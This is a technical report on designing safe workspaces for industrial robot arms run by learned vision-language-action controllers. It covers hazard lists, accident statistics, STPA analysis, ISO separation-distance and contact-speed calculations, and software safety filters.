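The hazards also include the back of the robot. In 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator between its back end and a safety pole, fatally injuring him, according to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that the operator had apparently thought that end was safe. With a learned controller, the assessment's time limits should cover the model version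 as well as gripper wear, so the designer has to reopen the assessment when the model changes.

The designer lists everyone who works on or near the robot, including people other than the worker and the supervisor. A technician clears jams and wipes the camera lenses, a cleaner sweeps under the bench, an engineer installs new versions of the model, and an agency worker may be there for the first time. For each task these people do, the designer looks for ways the machine could hurt them. During a handover, the gripper could close on a finger, the arm could trap a hand against the bench, or the part could fall on a foot. While the technician wipes a lens, the main danger is that the arm starts moving.

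For each situation, the designer estimates how severe the injury could be, how often and for how long people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid the harm. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, has a chart that converts such estimates into a required performance level. In the chart, injury is slight or serious, exposure is rare or frequent, and avoiding harm is possible or scarcely possible.

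Suppose the arm at the bench could crush a finger against a clamp, the worker's hand is there at every handover, and the worker could hardly pull away in time. The chart then gives level e, the strictest, before any allowance for how unlikely the event is. If the designer decides the worker could pull away, the chart gives level d. An optimistic guess about human reactions therefore lowers the reliability required of the safety function.

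In practice, risk assessments can be narrow. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined three from large Korean electronics manufacturers. One covered a workplace where workers loaded camera modules less than 2 m from a robot, with no barrier in between. The company applied the criteria in ISO 12100 and found 27 hazards, of which 21 were mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. None of the three assessments considered the workers' stress, the organisation of the work or the alarm systems. A designer who doesn't consider tight deadlines may not foresee that someone will reach into a running machine to save time.

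### Deaths and injuries on record

Designers can check their lists of hazards against accident records. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim, and 34 of the deaths involved robots fixed in one place.

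Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths, or 59%. The descriptions specify the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of these it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Layne suggests that the increase may come from fuller descriptions in later years, in which case the true share for the whole period would be higher than 59%.

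South Korea's records show a similar pattern among injuries. Of the 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 that Lee and colleagues collected, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The remaining 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but typically during abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. Robots caught or crushed people in 191 cases and collided with them in 134. Hands and fingers were injured most often, in 113 cases.

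Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous place. That label is of limited use to designers, because ISO 12100 calls on them to foresee behaviour such as reaching in to free a jammed part while production is held up.

US employers must file a report after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission, and these reports cover severe but mostly non-fatal injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly leg and foot fractures. Sanders and colleagues conclude that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities.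 At the illustrative bench, a scanner that reliably detects a torso but not a finger would miss the part of the worker closest to the gripper.

Workers' compensation claims include many minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Many had little to do with which movements the robot selected. Overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts, led to 222 claims, and the robot had no power in 202 cases. Temporary-work agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them from people placed in manufacturing. This is a good reason to include agency workers in the list of people at risk.

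Suresh and colleagues also classify 76% of the claims as involving collaborative work with a robot. This figure can't be taken as the share of injuries that happened in collaborative applications as the current standard defines them, because the claims start in 2001, years before robots designed to share space with people were common, and the reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences. They could confirm in only 31% of cases that the robot had no cage.

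### Two deaths during troubleshooting

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped production in a cell with several robots at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, went in with three co-workers to clear the fault, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023). None of them had followed the lockout procedure, in which workers cut the power and lock the switch so nobody can turn the machine back on. A robot restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea.

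In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did nothing to stop them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. On two other occasions, the supervisors themselves entered without lockout. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule, and the court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate. In 2023, a judge upheld most of the 51 safety violations OSHA had cited. Ajin nominally had human oversight, since the supervisors were present and had the authority to intervene, but they had come to accept the dangerous practice as normal.

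The other death happened on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The employee watched three robots complete two full cycles without trouble and entered one robot's area during the third cycle. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. This account comes from OSHA's summary, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*.

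It is unclear whether the operator could see the employee go in. An operator at the controls with a clear view might have had time to stop the robot as the employee entered, but probably not once the arm was coming down. A programmed robot normally repeats its movements, but the two successful cycles did not protect the employee either.

### Whether anyone could have pressed a stop

Neither Layne nor Lee and colleagues counted how many victims or people nearby could have pressed a stop button in time. Individual cases suggest several reasons why nobody did.

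Some victims were alone, and others were near people who did not know what to do. In the first recorded US robot death, at a car plant in 1979, Layne notes that the robot kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found the victim. When a robot crushed the maintenance worker Kenji Urada in Japan in 1981, his colleagues did not know that opening the safety fence would cut the power, according to Posch, and they watched until someone managed to turn the robot off.

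Victims may also defeat a safeguard without meaning to. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker who went into a machine while troubleshooting a laser in February 2019 and closed the door behind them. The door had an interlock, a switch meant to keep the machine from running while the door is open, so closing it from the inside probably removed that protection. Any emergency stop outside the door would have been out of the worker's reach.

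A stop could have helped in some of these cases, particularly by freeing a trapped person sooner. In most of them, though, cutting the power before anyone entered would have been more dependable. The oversight plan for the illustrative bench therefore has to cover the technician cleaning the lens as carefully as the worker receiving parts.

### Lawsuits and gaps in the evidence

The records contain little about robots controlled by learned models. Layne's data end in 2017, the Korean data in 2019, the Ohio data in 2020 and Sanders and colleagues' data in 2022, before factories began to try VLAs. Layne notes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

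In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes the humanoid robots being tested at BMW, sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure AI denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His allegations are not established facts, and they do not show that a robot has injured anyone.

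*Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) describes another suit, which alleges that a delivery robot injured an Arizona State University employee in 2023. Even if a court agrees, an accident with a campus delivery robot would be weak evidence about factory robots.

Humanoids have also had little time to injure people at close range. Agility Robotics did not unveil a humanoid designed to work safely near people until September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls the unveiling a milestone for the industry. We should therefore expect few recorded injuries whether or not the robots are safe.

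The older records can't be used to calculate an injury rate either, because nobody knows how many hours people spent near the robots. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate rates. Lee and colleagues write that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other developed countries, but South Korea also has unusually many robots for its workforce.

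Robot injuries also have no standard code, so researchers have to search for keywords, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Keyword searches can miss relevant cases and pick up irrelevant ones. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" list 20 cases from January 2019 to February 2024, including a death from natural causes and a burn from an electrical arc.

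Minor contacts are probably the largest gap in injury claims data. Suresh and colleagues note that workers may not file a claim because they fear retaliation or lost work time, and a bump that leaves only a bruise would rarely lead to a claim. Records of such contacts would be valuable evidence for a collaborative application, since the same unexpected movement that bruises an arm might also injure an eye. An employer can collect this evidence by logging every unplanned contact, including harmless ones.

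### Hazards that a learned controller adds

Designers cannot yet use accident records to list the hazards specific to learned controllers, so they have to work them out from how the controllers operate.

Unfamiliar scenes are the most general problem. A VLA produces an action for any picture, including one unlike anything in its training data. If the worker puts on gloves the colour of the brackets, the model may treat a hand as a part and try to grip it. The arm may move as smoothly as it does when the model is right, so its motion gives the worker no warning.

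The model can also misread an instruction. "Give me the other one" depends on which part the worker means, and "don't let go yet" contains "let go", the action the worker wants to prevent. In a noisy factory, the microphone may pick up half a sentence or a request from the next bench. Someone can also press the wrong button on a programmed robot, but a button has a fixed set of results, while a misunderstood sentence could lead to any movement the arm can make.

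The arm can change course suddenly because the model keeps choosing new actions. For example, there may be two good paths for bringing a bracket to a worker, one on each side of a clamp. The model may start on the left and then switch to the right after a slight change in the picture. Either path could be harmless by itself, but a worker who saw the arm go left may already have reached into the space on the right. The arm needs 0.25 m to stop from full speed, so if it swerves towards a hand 0.20 m away, the automatic stop cannot prevent contact.

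The gripper may also hold something unsafe. A person who programs a robot usually knows which parts it will pick up, but a robot controlled by a VLA may be able to grip almost anything on the bench, including a knife someone left there. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) describes collision experiments in which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) fitted a robot arm with tools such as screwdrivers and knives. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue. The paper also reports tests with force detection and automatic stopping. A designer who relies on such a stop still has to test it with the sharpest object the robot could pick up.

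Learned control may also give people more reasons to approach the robot. Cameras need cleaning, and failed grasps leave parts in awkward places. An engineer cannot find the cause of a strange movement by reading a program, so may want to stand close and watch the robot repeat it. Given how many people have died while troubleshooting ordinary robots, the extra time near the robot could matter as much as the model's mistakes during normal work.

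### System-theoretic process analysis

Traditional methods of hazard analysis often begin with a failed component, such as a broken sensor, and trace the consequences. They can easily miss accidents in which every component works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with commands instead. It suits learned controllers because it counts a bad command as a problem even if nothing has broken, and because it includes people in the analysis in the same way as software.

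The analysis has four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. At the illustrative bench, the loss is an injury, and one such condition is the arm moving while part of a person is in its path. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls the robot, with commands going down and information coming back up. The diagram includes the worker, the supervisor, the VLA and the safety functions.

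In the next step, the analysts take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- nobody gives it when it is necessary
- someone or something gives it when it is dangerous
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it ends too soon or lasts too long.

The table applies this to four commands at the bench, with the two kinds of timing error in one column.

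| Command | Missing | Wrong | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA opens the gripper | The gripper holds on while the worker pulls, and the part cuts the worker's hand | The gripper drops a 2 kg part that nobody is holding | The gripper opens before the worker has a firm grip |
| Safety system triggers a protective stop | The scanner misses a hand behind a box, and the arm keeps moving | The arm stops while pressing on a hand and keeps it trapped | The arm starts to brake when it is already too close |
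| Worker presses the emergency stop | The worker has both hands on a part and cannot press it | The worker presses the button for the next bench | The worker presses it after the arm has made contact |
| Supervisor resumes work after a stop | The robot stays idle, and the worker reaches in to free the part without cutting the power | The supervisor restarts the robot while a technician is cleaning the camera | The supervisor restarts the robot before the worker has moved back |

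A protective stop is usually the safe choice, but not when the robot's arm is already pressing on someone, so the designer needs to provide a way to release the person, such as a brake that a co-worker can open by hand.

In the last step, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe command might occur. A supervisor might restart the robot while a technician is inside because the screen shows that the fault has cleared but does not show the technician. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a similar accident on 2 December 2024. An 18-year-old worker was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure, where the entrance sensors had stopped the robot as he went in. A co-worker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him.

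This event fits a known pattern. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* groups 303 accident reports into seven types, including unexpected activation and faulty commands. At the illustrative bench, the restart command must therefore have no effect while anyone is inside the marked zone, and the technician must be able to lock off the power and keep the key.

A worker may press the emergency stop late or not at all for several reasons, and a better button may not remove them. The worker may be looking at the bracket, may expect the arm to correct itself, or may need longer to react than the arm needs to reach them. If reaction-time experiments show that a person cannot act soon enough, the designer has to assign that hazard to an automatic function.

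STPA lists unsafe commands without estimating how often each will occur, so the designer still needs the estimates of severity, exposure and avoidability from ISO 12100 to decide which to deal with first. The list also depends on what the analysts can imagine. A team that includes the technician who clears the jams is more likely to know that people reach behind the clamp when the supervisor is slow to answer.

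## Setting speed, distance and force limits

After listing the hazards, designers use automatic safeguards for as many of them as they can. These limit the arm's speed, how close it gets to people or the force of a contact, whatever the controller commands. When calculating the limits for a programmed robot, the designer can work from the movements in the program. The arm at the illustrative bench is under learned control, so the designer has to assume that it could head straight for the worker at the highest speed the safety functions permit.

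### Four safeguards and what they measure

The 2011 edition of ISO's standard for robot applications listed four methods of working near people but gave few details. ISO added the details in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of them into the 2025 edition, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026). IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration in the new edition: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The remaining method from 2011, monitored standstill, is now defined as a safety function.

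| Safeguard | What the robot does near a person | What the safety system has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | Stays still with its motors powered | Whether anyone is in the zone, and whether any joint moves |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as the person steers it | The person's grip on an enabling device, and the arm's speed |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows down, and stops before the person can reach it | The person's position, and the arm's position and speed |
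| Power and force limiting | Keeps moving, but gently enough for contact to stay within set limits | The arm's force or joint torque, speed and position |

Monitored standstill suits a worker who needs to reach in briefly, because work can resume without restarting the motors. If a joint moves during the standstill, the safety system cuts the power. During hand guiding, the person chooses the movement without input from the VLA.

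Speed and separation monitoring depends on detecting people, usually with laser scanners or light curtains. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) identifies ISO 13855 as the standard for using such contactless devices. Power and force limiting can work without detecting anyone. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that this method normally needs safe monitoring of force or torque, speed, and position, with position monitored to keep the arm away from sensitive areas such as the head and neck.

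A protective stop needs performance level d by default. Monitored standstill and speed-and-separation monitoring both rely on that stop, so designers should expect them to need level d too. For power and force limiting, DGUV's guidance calls for level d and category 3, an architecture in which no single fault disables the function. An ordinary camera feeding a VLA has no such rating, even if the model recognises people well.

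Robot makers have to supply many of these functions. Universal Robots, which makes arms for collaborative applications, says the part of the standard for robot makers now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few in 2011. It expects ISO's old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

When integrators check contact forces, DGUV does not allow them to count any limit on speed or force that is not a safety function. They have to switch such limits off or assume the worst case. This rule matters particularly for learned controllers. A VLA trained to slow down near people may be more pleasant to work with, but integrators cannot count that slowing in the calculation.

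### Calculating the separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap the system may allow between a person and any moving part of the robot that could hurt them, according to the definition that Certifico reproduces from ISO's 2016 specification. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formula is now in a binding annex of the 2025 edition. It adds up everything that can close the gap before the arm comes to rest:

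S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react and t_s is the time the arm takes to stop. The stopping distance is d_s, C is an allowance for intrusion and Z is an allowance for errors in measuring position. At the illustrative bench, the terms are:

- **0.64 m for the person's approach.** Someone walking at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption when the system does not measure walking speed, keeps coming for the full 0.4 s.
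- **0.10 m for the robot's travel during the reaction.** The arm continues at 1.0 m/s for 0.1 s before it starts to brake.
- **0.15 m for the robot's stopping distance.**
- **0.20 m for allowances.** Suppose that 0.15 m of this covers how far a hand can enter the detection zone before the sensor responds, and 0.05 m covers errors in position.

The total is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. An arm moving at full speed has to start braking before anyone comes closer than this.

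The error allowance mainly covers uncertainty about the person's position. In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Faroni, Spanò and colleagues put the uncertainty of human tracking at up to a few centimetres, while an industrial robot can typically measure its own position to within a millimetre.

The intrusion allowance can be much larger than 0.15 m. If a scanner near the floor detects legs but not an outstretched arm, the designer has to allow for the length of the arm, traditionally taken as 0.85 m. The separation distance at the bench then rises to 1.79 m. A hand can also move faster than a walking body, and at 2.0 m/s the person's approach takes up 0.80 m instead of 0.64 m.

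The person's approach makes up more than half of the 1.09 m, so slowing the robot has a limited effect on the required distance. If the arm always brakes at the same rate, the required distance is 0.69 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.51 m at 0.25 m/s. As the speed approaches zero, the distance falls only to 0.36 m, because the person can still walk 0.16 m during the reaction time and the allowances stay the same.

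Speed and separation monitoring cannot cover a handover, because the worker's hand has to be at the gripper. The arm can move quickly under this monitoring while it fetches a part from a distant shelf, but a different safeguard has to take over as it nears the worker.

The formula also depends on accurate stopping data. A heavy load makes the arm take longer to stop, and a VLA might pick up something heavier than the intended 2 kg bracket. The designer should use the stopping distance for the heaviest object the gripper could lift, or add a safety function that detects an overload.

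Faroni and colleagues write that real installations often use fixed zones, or only detect whether a person is present, instead of adjusting the speed continuously. In their test cell, the robot stopped when the person was within 0.6 m and ran at a quarter of normal speed up to 0.8 m, half speed up to 1.2 m and three-quarter speed up to 1.6 m. Such zones are easier to check than a continuous formula, but they can slow the robot more than necessary. The arm at the illustrative bench could run at full speed from 1.09 m under the formula, but only from 1.6 m with those zones.

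### Calculating a safe contact speed

Power and force limiting allows contact, so the designer needs to know how fast the arm can hit someone without exceeding the permitted force. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive this speed step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, using a simple model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring.

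The arm has mass m_R and hits a stationary body part of mass m_H at speed v. The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is when the force on the tissue is highest. Conservation of momentum gives this common speed as m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before the impact, and the spring has stored the difference. This difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass, m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the speed limit:

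v = F / √(μ × k)

ISO's specification derives the same formula from the assumption that the collision dissipates all the energy lost. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before the two masses separate and so does not depend on whether they then bounce apart.

The specification calculates the robot's mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full load, which at the bench is 15/2 + 2 = 9.5 kg. The values for the body come from the table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*.

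For the hand, the force limit is 140 N, the stiffness is 75 N/mm and the effective mass is 0.6 kg. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 N for a free impact, in which the hand can move away. The reduced mass is 0.6 × 9.5 / 10.1 = 0.564 kg, so the speed limit is

280 / √(0.564 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s.

The chest has the same force limit and softer tissue, at 25 N/mm, but an effective mass of 40 kg. The reduced mass is 40 × 9.5 / 49.5 = 7.68 kg, so the speed limit is

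280 / √(7.68 × 25,000) = 0.64 m/s.

An arm moving at 1.0 m/s stays within the limit for the hand but exceeds the limit for the chest. In the model, it hits the hand with 206 N and the chest with 438 N. The hand is light and moves away quickly, while the heavier chest stays in place, so its tissue absorbs more energy.

These results also apply under the 2025 edition. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO included the limits unchanged in Annex M, and Hartmann and colleagues also found that the values were the same. The annex is informative, which means it gives guidance rather than binding requirements, but Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential in practice because the main text refers to it.

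The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person. If the worker's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s while the arm approaches at 1.0 m/s, they meet at 1.5 m/s, and contact with the hand also exceeds the limit. A cap on the robot's speed must therefore allow for the worker's movement.

### Clamping, sharp edges and the head

A hand trapped between the gripper and the bench cannot move away. The specification therefore does not double the force limit in this case, but it still sets the hand's effective mass at 0.6 kg, which gives a speed limit of 0.68 m/s at the bench. Zanella and colleagues argue that a clamped body part should be treated as immovable, as if its mass were infinite. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 9.5 kg, and the limit falls to 0.17 m/s.

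The difference is too large to ignore at a bench where the worker's hand is near hard surfaces all day. The stricter method is better because it matches the physics of a hand that cannot recoil. The table uses it for clamped contact, with the same arm mass and load as before.

| Body region | Highest speed, free impact | Highest speed, clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 1.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
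| Lower arms and wrists | 1.24 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Chest | 0.64 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Face | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The formula covers only the energy of the moving arm. The motors can keep pressing after the first impact, so the arm also needs a force or torque limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a limit of 280 N during the first half second of a clamping contact and 140 N after that. DGUV advises designers to prevent clamping where they can and to confine any remaining clamping to the upper limbs.

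DGUV requires a contact to meet both a force limit and a pressure limit, and the pressure limit is the one that matters for sharp edges. For small contact areas, the permissible force rises in proportion to the area, as DGUV (2019) shows with a threshold curve. The lowest pressure limit for the hand is 190 N/cm², on the back of the hand. If the corner of a bracket touches the hand over 0.1 cm², the permissible force is 19 N, or 38 N in a free impact. The model gives a speed limit of 0.18 m/s for a free impact, down from 1.36 m/s, and about 0.02 m/s for a clamped hand. These figures are rough, since tissue under a sharp corner may not behave like the model's spring, but they show why the shape of the part can matter more than the speed of the arm.

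Rounding or padding the corner can let the robot move faster by increasing the contact area. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the area from 1 cm² to 2 cm² would double the allowable speed, but this holds only while pressure is a tighter constraint than force. For the back of the hand, the 140 N force limit becomes the tighter constraint at about 0.74 cm², and increasing the area beyond that doesn't allow a higher speed.

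DGUV's other suggestions include elastic grippers and paths that turn edges away from the operator. A programmer can write such a path, but a VLA may hold the same bracket differently each time. DGUV also considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration. At the illustrative bench, the designer could keep sharp-edged parts out of the robot's reach or have the robot deliver them in a smooth-sided tray.

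The force limit for the head is not doubled, even for a free impact. At 1.0 m/s, the arm would strike with about seven times the force allowed for the face. DGUV says the layout should generally rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and that there must never be contact with the eyes or larynx. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition adds a requirement for a specific risk assessment of contact with the face or head.

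A safety function that limits the gripper's height keeps it below the face of a worker standing upright. But DGUV also tells designers to expect people to lean in to watch the process or grab a falling part. If the designer cannot keep the worker's head out of the arm's path, a transparent guard is better than an instruction not to lean in.

Learned control also changes how the integrator chooses which contacts to check. DGUV says careful path planning may reduce the measurements on a finished robot to a few selected scenarios. A VLA has no fixed path, so the integrator has to consider every movement the safety functions allow when selecting them.

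### How researchers measured the limits

The pressure limits come from an experiment that DGUV commissioned from the University of Mainz to find the point at which pressure becomes painful. The researchers tested 100 adults at 29 places on the body. They pressed slowly with a small angular plunger, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The published limits are the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. A contact within the limits may therefore still hurt.

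DGUV's research institute based the force limits on a review of 180 published sources. It chose values below the threshold for minor injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injury severity. The limits are doubled for free impacts because the literature supports a factor of at least two. DGUV considers the limits sufficiently conservative.

In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) describe the limits in ISO's specification as preliminary and say they come from a literature survey whose results nobody had verified on people. Given the Mainz experiment, this criticism applies more to the force limits than to the pressure limits. It also applies to the stiffness values, which affect every speed in the table above.

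Between 2015 and 2019, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF tested over 100 people, using a pendulum to imitate impacts and another device to apply pinching loads. It used the results to calculate new limits for all 29 places on the body. Behrens and Zimmermann warn against combining these limits with the old stiffness values, because measuring devices built to those values would then give incorrect results. A designer should therefore take a complete set of values from one source.

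Even good measurements at 29 points leave most of the body untested. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that pain thresholds vary substantially even within small areas of skin, so a limit measured at one point may not hold for the whole region.

People also vary in how much force causes them pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 40 men at 29 places on the body. The average force at which pain began ranged from 24 N at the most sensitive place to 107 N at the least sensitive. At the most sensitive place, the standard deviation was 17 N, so some men felt pain at a small fraction of the force that others tolerated. The average force they could just bear ranged from 90 N to 430 N, depending on the place. ISO's force limits are mostly between 110 N and 220 N, which suggests that a permitted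 contact would have hurt many of these men. The comparison is imperfect, because ISO's force limits are meant to prevent injury and the size and shape of the contact surface affect when pain begins.

Tests that imitate collisions haven't settled what the force limits should be. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the pressure at which a collision became painful at 15 places on the bodies of 90 Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* covers impacts on 37 people at two places on the body, and reports that results differed considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions. Two of the three Korean samples included only men, a serious gap because the limits are supposed to protect the whole workforce.

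ISO has also drafted a technical report on contact limits for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery* (2025), but has referred the final draft back to committee. The report covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it would not resolve the problem of the head. For now, a calculated limit of 0.64 m/s is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. It is useful for ruling out an arm that hits the chest at 1.0 m/s, but it would be unwise to rely on it to run the arm at 0.63 m/s. The integrator still has to measure contact forces on the finished application.

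### The cost in cycle time

Suppose the designer of the illustrative bench caps the arm at 0.15 m/s, just below the limit for a clamped hand, whenever it could touch the worker, and keeps it away from the worker's face. The separation formula gives a distance of 0.45 m at 0.15 m/s, so the arm has to slow to that speed before it gets closer than 0.45 m. It then takes 3 s to cover the remaining distance, compared with about half a second at full speed. Each handover takes roughly 2.5 s longer, which adds up to 21 minutes over a shift with 500 handovers.

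In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Faroni, Spanò and colleagues measured how much time a robot in a real cell lost by slowing down near a person. The robot placed small items into one of four boxes while an operator packed, inspected and refilled nearby. When it chose boxes at random, it averaged 60% of its normal speed and took 24.7 s per task. If only the speed changed, the task would have taken about 15 s with nobody around, so the slowdowns added roughly two thirds to the time.

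They addressed this by changing the order of the work. They collected about 90 minutes of data and trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow the robot on the way to each box. The robot then chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown. The time per task fell by 25%, to 18.6 s. In a second version of the task, in which full boxes stayed in place until all four were full, it fell by 19%. The gain in simulation was about 12%.

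A simpler rule, choosing the box farthest from the operator at that moment, barely helped, because the operator kept moving. In simulation, tasks took 6% to 9% longer with networks trained on the wrong zones than with the correctly trained one.

This approach is attractive because it leaves the safety functions unchanged. A wrong prediction wastes time, but the robot still slows down when the operator comes near. However, the evidence comes from one cell, with a single run of about 25 minutes per method in the first version. The operator also had to press a button at the start of each operation to tell the system which operation it was. According to the paper, the method is best suited to structured tasks, which may exclude some of the varied work that a factory would want a VLA to do.

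Other researchers try to raise the speed limits themselves. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, across its whole workspace. If the system cannot identify which part of the body the arm might hit, the limit has to be safe for the face, which restricts this arm to between 0.10 and 0.15 m/s. If the system could reliably recognise less sensitive regions and rule out clamping, the arm could move more than ten times as fast. Part of the gain comes from calculating the arm's effective mass for each posture and direction, because the specification's rule of using half the moving mass is often too cautious. In some postures, however, that rule permits too high a speed.

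The tenfold figure is a calculation, and most factories could not achieve it today. Zanella and colleagues attribute this partly to immature sensing and partly to smaller companies' preference for simple, cheap systems. If a camera mistakes a face for a forearm, the robot may be moving ten times too fast, so the recognition software becomes a safety function and has to be as reliable as any other safety function.

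Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead use the motors to make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the permitted speed in the formula. Their controller reached higher speeds than conventional ones in simulations of two arms. But under DGUV's rule on safety functions, an integrator could use the lower mass in the formula only if the control software that produces it were safety-rated.

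A soft covering on the arm is a simpler option. In one position tested for the soft-skin study, the speed limit for a KUKA iiwa arm was 0.16 m/s under the standard calculation for the later phase of contact, and 0.32 m/s when the calculation included the softness of the skin. But padding on the arm doesn't protect a person from the corner of a bracket held in the gripper.

Slow robots can still be worthwhile. Zanella and colleagues cite operational studies in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people alone. But Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurement and documentation requirements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, which they suggest may discourage collaboration where it is not strictly necessary.

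At some benches, it might be sensible for the arm to set each bracket on a tray and withdraw before the worker reaches for it, so that the hand and the gripper are never in the same place at the same time. The arm can then move quickly for most of its path, and the worker doesn't have to wait for a robot moving at 0.15 m/s.

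## Constraining a learned controller's actions in software

A safety filter replaces any proposed action that would break a limit with the closest action that stays within the limits. It can therefore steer the arm, whereas certified limits on distance and force can only slow or stop it. With a filter, the arm may be able to pass around the shoulder of a worker leaning over the bench instead of making a protective stop.

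### From a proposed action to a permitted one

A common type of filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. For a limit on distance, h can be the arm's distance from the person minus the minimum allowed distance. It is positive while the arm is far enough away, zero at the limit and negative once the arm is too close.

A filter that acted only when h reached zero would act too late, because the arm can't stop instantly. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

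dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant the designer chooses. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the arm starts on the safe side of the limit and obeys this condition at every instant, it stays there. Engineers call this property forward invariance.

Many actions may satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to what the model wanted. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write this choice as an optimisation:

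choose u to minimise ½‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0

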